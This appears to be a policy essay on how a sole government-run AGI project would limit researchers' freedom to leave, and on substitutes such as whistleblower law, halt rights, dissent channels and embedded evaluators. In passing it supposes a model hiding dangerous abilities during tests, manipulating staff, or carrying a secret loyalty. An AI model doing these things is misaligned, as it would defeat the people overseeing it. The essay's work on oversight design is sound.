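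The government charged Drake over documents and false statements after he had gone to the press, not for using internal channels, and he acted before Congress passed the intelligence reprisal ban. But using official channels first gave him no protection once he went further. A person who has complained about a secret programme is also an obvious suspect when information about it leaks. Staff who knew about the searches could reasonably have feared making even an authorised complaint.

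Edward Snowden, who gave reporters a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, cited Drake's treatment as a reason for not relying on internal channels. He might have gone to the press anyway. But if a sole AI project punished someone who had first complained internally, the next dissenter might skip that step and expose more of the project's secrets.

### Thirty people who spoke up

Drake's is only one case, and a famous one. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) looks for broader patterns in a random sample of 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases began between 1978 and 2020. Thirteen concerned government organisations, and intelligence was the most common field, with six cases.

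Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases Beri and Baker studied. The range reflects missing information rather than statistical error, since they found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent of them, although it helped the careers of at least 17 percent.

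Fear of retaliation had discouraged between 43 and 83 percent of them before they spoke. Doubt that anybody would act on their report was almost as common, at 40 to 83 percent. A law against reprisals would not remove that doubt. The researcher in California, for instance, might keep her job and still decide that it was not worth reporting to an official who could not stop the model.

The sample contains only people who made a report, so it cannot show how many others stayed silent out of fear. Suppose 100 people discover a danger and 60 of them fear retaliation. If 12 of those 60 report it, along with 20 of the other 40, then 37.5 percent of the whistleblowers were afraid, compared with 60 percent of everyone who knew. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by collecting information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but they found too little to publish separate figures.

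The retaliation rate in this sample could overstate or understate the rate for whistleblowers in general. Famous cases may include more reprisals than ordinary ones, because a dismissal or prosecution makes a story more newsworthy. But the people who expected the worst treatment may never have spoken. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 percent.

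The order in which people reported is more relevant to a secret project. Half of the 30 people in the sample first told someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside. Beri and Baker note that other research has found the same pattern. Whistleblowers in a classified AI project could take their concerns as far as an inspector general or an intelligence committee. If that failed, many people in the sample would have gone next to a reporter or a campaign group, but doing so could be a crime for the project's staff.

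### Would she be safer as a public employee?

A defender of a state-run project could reply that public employees often have stronger rights than private ones. Most American companies can dismiss staff without a reason, while career civil servants can usually demand a reason and appeal the decision. The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects most federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, though Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers only government staff. Before SB 53, a federal researcher worried about a lawful but dangerous AI model would often have had better protection than a researcher at a California company.

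The Whistleblower Protection Act sometimes protects civil servants who go to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The Transportation Security Administration fired him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act could protect him, because only an agency regulation, not a law passed by Congress, prohibited the disclosure. SB 53 would not expressly protect a private researcher who gave a similar warning to a newspaper.

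However, the information MacLean disclosed was not classified. The Act protects disclosures of classified information only if they are made to certain authorised recipients, and it excludes the main intelligence agencies. Constitutional protection is also limited. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the right to free speech does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. A safety researcher's report that a model has failed its tests would be such a statement.

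The reply is therefore right about an open civilian agency, where the researcher might gain more from civil-service protection than she lost when rival laboratories closed, especially if she wanted to stay and argue. It is much weaker for a classified agency, and weakest for an intelligence programme. She could be better protected at a private contractor with an unclassified contract than at a government agency running a secret project.

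Even the better protection depends on officials the president may be able to remove. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, and the next month he fired the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees. A private company cannot replace the attorney general of California when an employee complains about the company, but in a state-run project the president could want a model declared safe and also choose the officials who hear complaints about that declaration.

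Delay would weaken her position under almost any of these laws. The Supreme Court ruled in MacLean's case nearly nine years after his dismissal. If the researcher's case took as long, she could win her job back long after the project had acted on the declaration she disputed.

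## Proposed substitutes for the freedom to leave

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after an employer has punished them. A sole project could also give its staff ways to contest a safety declaration before it takes effect. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out such a system for a government-run project, without taking a position on whether the government should run one.

### One objection, from the first report to the final vote

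Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples comes to suspect, partway through a model's training, that it is hiding dangerous abilities during tests.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, an internal audit team that checks whether the project follows its own safety rules, and a separate risk-monitoring team that estimates the chance of a catastrophe. Having several recipients would make it harder for one of them to hold back a report, as Groves did with Szilard's petition. But a manager could stop a researcher's objection before it reached any of them by deciding that an ambiguous result did not match any capability on the list.

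Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff be able to halt a training run immediately by going to one designated person, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and stay away from the model while serving, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The project's leaders could block a researcher's objection by appointing people who would stall. They could also choose a weaker version that Hastings-Woodhouse offers for projects worried about sabotage, in which staff could only request a pause and the audit or risk team would quickly decide whether to grant it.

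If training did stop, the researcher might have an hour to justify the pause to those two teams. If the teams found the threat credible, within hours the matter would go to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch. If not, training could resume without the board hearing about it. Leaders who controlled the teams' budgets and promotions would have a good chance of getting the answer they wanted.

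She could then turn to the project's *dissent channel*, an official procedure for recording a disagreement and having it answered. A panel from outside her chain of command, perhaps drawn from the auditors, would investigate and reach a conclusion, which she could appeal. A surrogate could present her case to keep her anonymous, though this would not hide her if only three people had run the test. Leaders could influence the result by choosing the panel or defining the question narrowly. They could also let the panel work slowly, because training would continue during the review unless the pause was still in force.

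The project would need the board's approval before it used the model internally. The technical teams would present a safety case and could leave out the researcher's result, so the board would depend on the risk-monitoring team to mention it. The board would also vote before and after pretraining, and whenever the project wanted to give the model more access or computing power.

The board would need a supermajority to approve a model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests basing the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. If approval required four votes out of five, two members could block a model by voting no, instead of the three needed under a simple majority. Suppose each member independently has an 80 percent chance of voting to approve. The board would then block the model about 26 percent of the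 time, compared with 6 percent under a simple majority.

However, the members might not be independent, because one president could appoint several of them and could choose experts who tend to vote yes. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how much danger they saw. A president might also remove members. Another of her models is the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

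Even so, the researcher would have more influence under this system than with no outside option and no formal powers. Unlike her bargaining power in the earlier game, a right to halt training would not depend on whether the managers needed her or whether she could leave. A similar right would have been more useful to Allan McDonald than refusing to sign. And because the project would have to win the vote, staff would not bear the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers bore.

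None of this would require sharing secrets with outsiders, but it could slow training. Suppose 500 people can halt training and each does so needlessly once every five years. These 100 false alarms a year would take up about 1 percent of the project's training time if each lasted an hour, and more than a quarter if each lasted a day. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require more senior approval the longer a pause went on. She points to Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Toyota's workers can usually see whether they have fixed the fault, though, while a researcher who suspects a model of deception may have no quick way to check.

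### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record

Hastings-Woodhouse bases her dissent channel on the NRC's Differing Professional Opinion process, which the agency created in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach 2020), written for the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, examined that process and the dissent channels of five other agencies.

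Any employee or contractor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can submit a dissent about a technical, legal or policy decision. They must first try to settle it informally or explain why they have not. The agency then appoints a panel of at least three people, if possible with relevant expertise and from outside the chain of command. One member is supposed to come from a list the dissenter provides. The panel and the dissenter agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, makes the decision. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official, whose answer is final.

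Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had nearly 3,000 employees, used the Differing Professional Opinion process just over three times a year between 2010 and 2018. They used the Non-Concurrence Process, which lets people object to a document they are working on before the decision becomes final, almost 15 times a year. Infrequent use could mean that staff settle most disputes informally, but surveys suggest that most are unwilling to use the Differing Professional Opinion process. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15 percent of the NRC's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern that way.

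Van Schooten and Schwellenbach give no overall figure for how often a dissent changed a decision. They write that policy changes, clarifications and commendations were "not uncommon" results at the NRC, although they found few public success stories across the six agencies. In 2019 an NRC employee who had objected to the agency's handling of a new reactor fuel lost at first but won changes to its procedures on appeal. The official who decided the appeal thanked him and said the changes protected public health and safety.

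The people who used the process were much less positive about its effect on their careers. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion reported negative consequences, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. In 2013, 75 percent of those who answered a survey about the Non-Concurrence Process said it had led to a worse performance rating. One scientist, Raymond Gallucci, wrote that after three dissents he was excluded from working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's expert. Troy Pruett, a regional director who had also filed dissents, complained that senior executives called them "nuclear bombs".

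These surveys covered few people and measured what they believed had happened to them, and some of those people might have had poor ratings anyway. But a colleague deciding whether to dissent would hear the same stories. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for years. According to Utility Dive, the NRC removed survey results from the copy it released, and a leaked copy showed that staff said they had missed promotions after using the programmes.

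Slow decisions would be a bigger problem for AI. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the agency recommended 120. A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so a decision that takes nine months can still make it safer, but an AI project might have replaced the disputed model by then. The Non-Concurrence Process would probably suit an AI project better because it deals with objections before managers have committed themselves.

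A sole project might also treat dissenters worse than the NRC does. The NRC regulates reactors that other organisations build and run, so dissent among its staff rarely threatens a product of its own. It can also publish case files if the dissenter asks, which a classified project usually could not do.

The State Department's Dissent Channel shows what can happen when an agency only has to receive and answer objections. In August 1974 Thomas Boyatt, a diplomat who worked on Cyprus, used it to criticise US policy during the crisis there. The department took four months to reply, twice the time its rules allowed. When a House committee subpoenaed the memo, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed Boyatt's text with other people's. Boyatt said this was to disguise what he had written. If the leaders of a sole project controlled what its board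 saw, they could disguise a researcher's objection in the same way.

### Evaluators inside the project

Outside evaluators could partly substitute for researchers who leave, because they would know the work and their careers would not depend on the project's managers. They would need to see models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

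In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but nobody had agreed on what that meant. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which called for each company to admit several evaluation organisations that had full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. The same day, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for access and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a reason to want customers to trust the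 models.

Anthropic went further, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six people.

The first results were encouraging because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping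 other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

OpenAI's programme was more restrictive. On 16 November it named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which studies their inner workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have access for six weeks, and OpenAI approves each staff member and decides what they may see. They cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can report which requests OpenAI refused. Their full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

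In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. That would presumably reveal who had made contact. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules make accidental leaks and false rumours less likely. But a researcher afraid of her managers could not raise concerns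 with the evaluators confidentially, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October she might be especially reluctant to try.

The promises remain voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December but have set no date for the auditors to finish. California has begun to build a legal framework, and Lau and colleagues note that it passed laws in September on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors.

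Competition made it easier to see where the pledges fell short, because critics could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. If a sole project gave evaluators six weeks and an approved list of employees, nobody could point to a competitor that allowed more. The law would have to provide the check that competition provides now. For instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, and the owners cannot choose or remove them.

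Embedded evaluators would slow a project only slightly unless their findings could delay a decision. They would learn its secrets, but a dozen evaluators would be a small addition to a staff of thousands. The project's leaders might object more to what the evaluators published than to their access.

### Paying for departures

A project could also reduce the cost of leaving. If it guaranteed the researcher in the earlier example the $3.75 million she stood to lose, she could object without risking her income. Guaranteeing the same amount to 20 leavers a year would cost $75 million, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that some forecasters expect a single data centre to cost. An independent trustee would have to hold the money, because otherwise managers could threaten to withhold it, as OpenAI did with vested equity.

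The payments could easily be too generous. As in the earlier game, a researcher with a very attractive exit would leave without objecting. A project that paid well for departures might lose all its critics, which a lazy monopoly would welcome. Paying only researchers who had recorded an objection would encourage them to speak up before leaving, but some would invent objections to get the money. One or two years' pay might be a reasonable compromise.

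With money, a dissenting researcher could again threaten to leave, but the threat would work only while the project needed her. To continue her research, she would need a post elsewhere that came with a security clearance. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, to develop ways of checking whether countries are keeping to limits on AI. Its staff would need less stringent clearances than the main project's staff. It could employ some dissenters, though Hastings-Woodhouse does not present it as a refuge for them.

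Such a post would preserve a researcher's skills better than her knowledge. She would learn little about the newest models unless the law also gave her a need to know, which would spread the project's secrets more widely. The government could still revoke her clearance, though a post with a congressional office or the GAO would give her an employer outside the president's control.

### An independent second team

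A project could have a second team repeat its most important tests instead of helping dissenters leave. If each team misses a dangerous ability 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9 percent of the time. The figure could stay close to 30 percent if the second team uses the same tests and assumptions as the first.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed audit and risk-monitoring teams come close to this. Her auditors would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail, and her risk team would have no part in managing the risks it estimates. She acknowledges that a 1983 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, stopped short of recommending separate staff for assessing and managing risk because they might communicate less, but she thinks the stakes in AI justify the separation.

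Both of her teams would work within the project and could lose their independence, as NASA's safety organisation did. A more independent team would have its own budget from Congress, its own computing power and a right to copies of the models. It could hire people who had fallen out with the main project, who could then use the copies to show whether they had been right. But a separate team would give spies a second place to steal the models from, and would delay each important decision.

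The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government kept its monopoly, but weapons designers could now change laboratories, and the laboratories could check each other's work. But Teller had wanted to go faster, and a second AI laboratory could likewise attract people who thought the first one was too cautious. The two might then race each other.

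### Keeping several projects

The most direct way to preserve the freedom to leave is to avoid creating a sole project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note its writers call rough, considers what safety and security benefits this would give up.

A merger would end the race between Western projects. Pooling their computing power could also increase the American lead over China, and a larger lead would leave more time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. A sole project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and probably the government's best protection against spies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a sole project could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that the least careful company would get ahead. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards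 if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

These are serious advantages, including for dissenters, because managers under less pressure might be more willing to listen. But Forethought doubts that a sole project would bring all of them. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal American models. A government that had created a sole project to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause it. A big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. Competition also sometimes encourages safety, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

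Forethought also points out that a sole project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and incentive to expose malpractice. This might make it easier for someone to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it considers the question very uncertain and warns against being confident that merging projects would help.

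The paper's most useful point for dissenters is that a sole project's checks and balances would depend on policy, which would make them easier to reverse than competition. The project's leaders could quietly weaken most of the substitutes for exit by appointing a compliant panel or cutting an auditor's budget. A government could also close a rival laboratory, for example by taking its computing power, but people would almost certainly notice.

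The government could keep a race between several projects under control by imposing the same pause thresholds and security standards on all of them, which would secure some of the benefits of a merger. If the work were secret, researchers could hold a clearance valid at every project, so that they could change employers without taking secrets to anyone who lacked one. Progress would still be slower than in a merged project, because the projects would divide the available computing power, and secrecy would be weaker, because people who moved would carry one project's methods to another.

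Two projects might be enough to give dissenters somewhere to go if each were free to hire the other's staff, but that freedom is not guaranteed. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Two AI projects that both answered to the government could easily reach a similar agreement and might defend it as a security measure.
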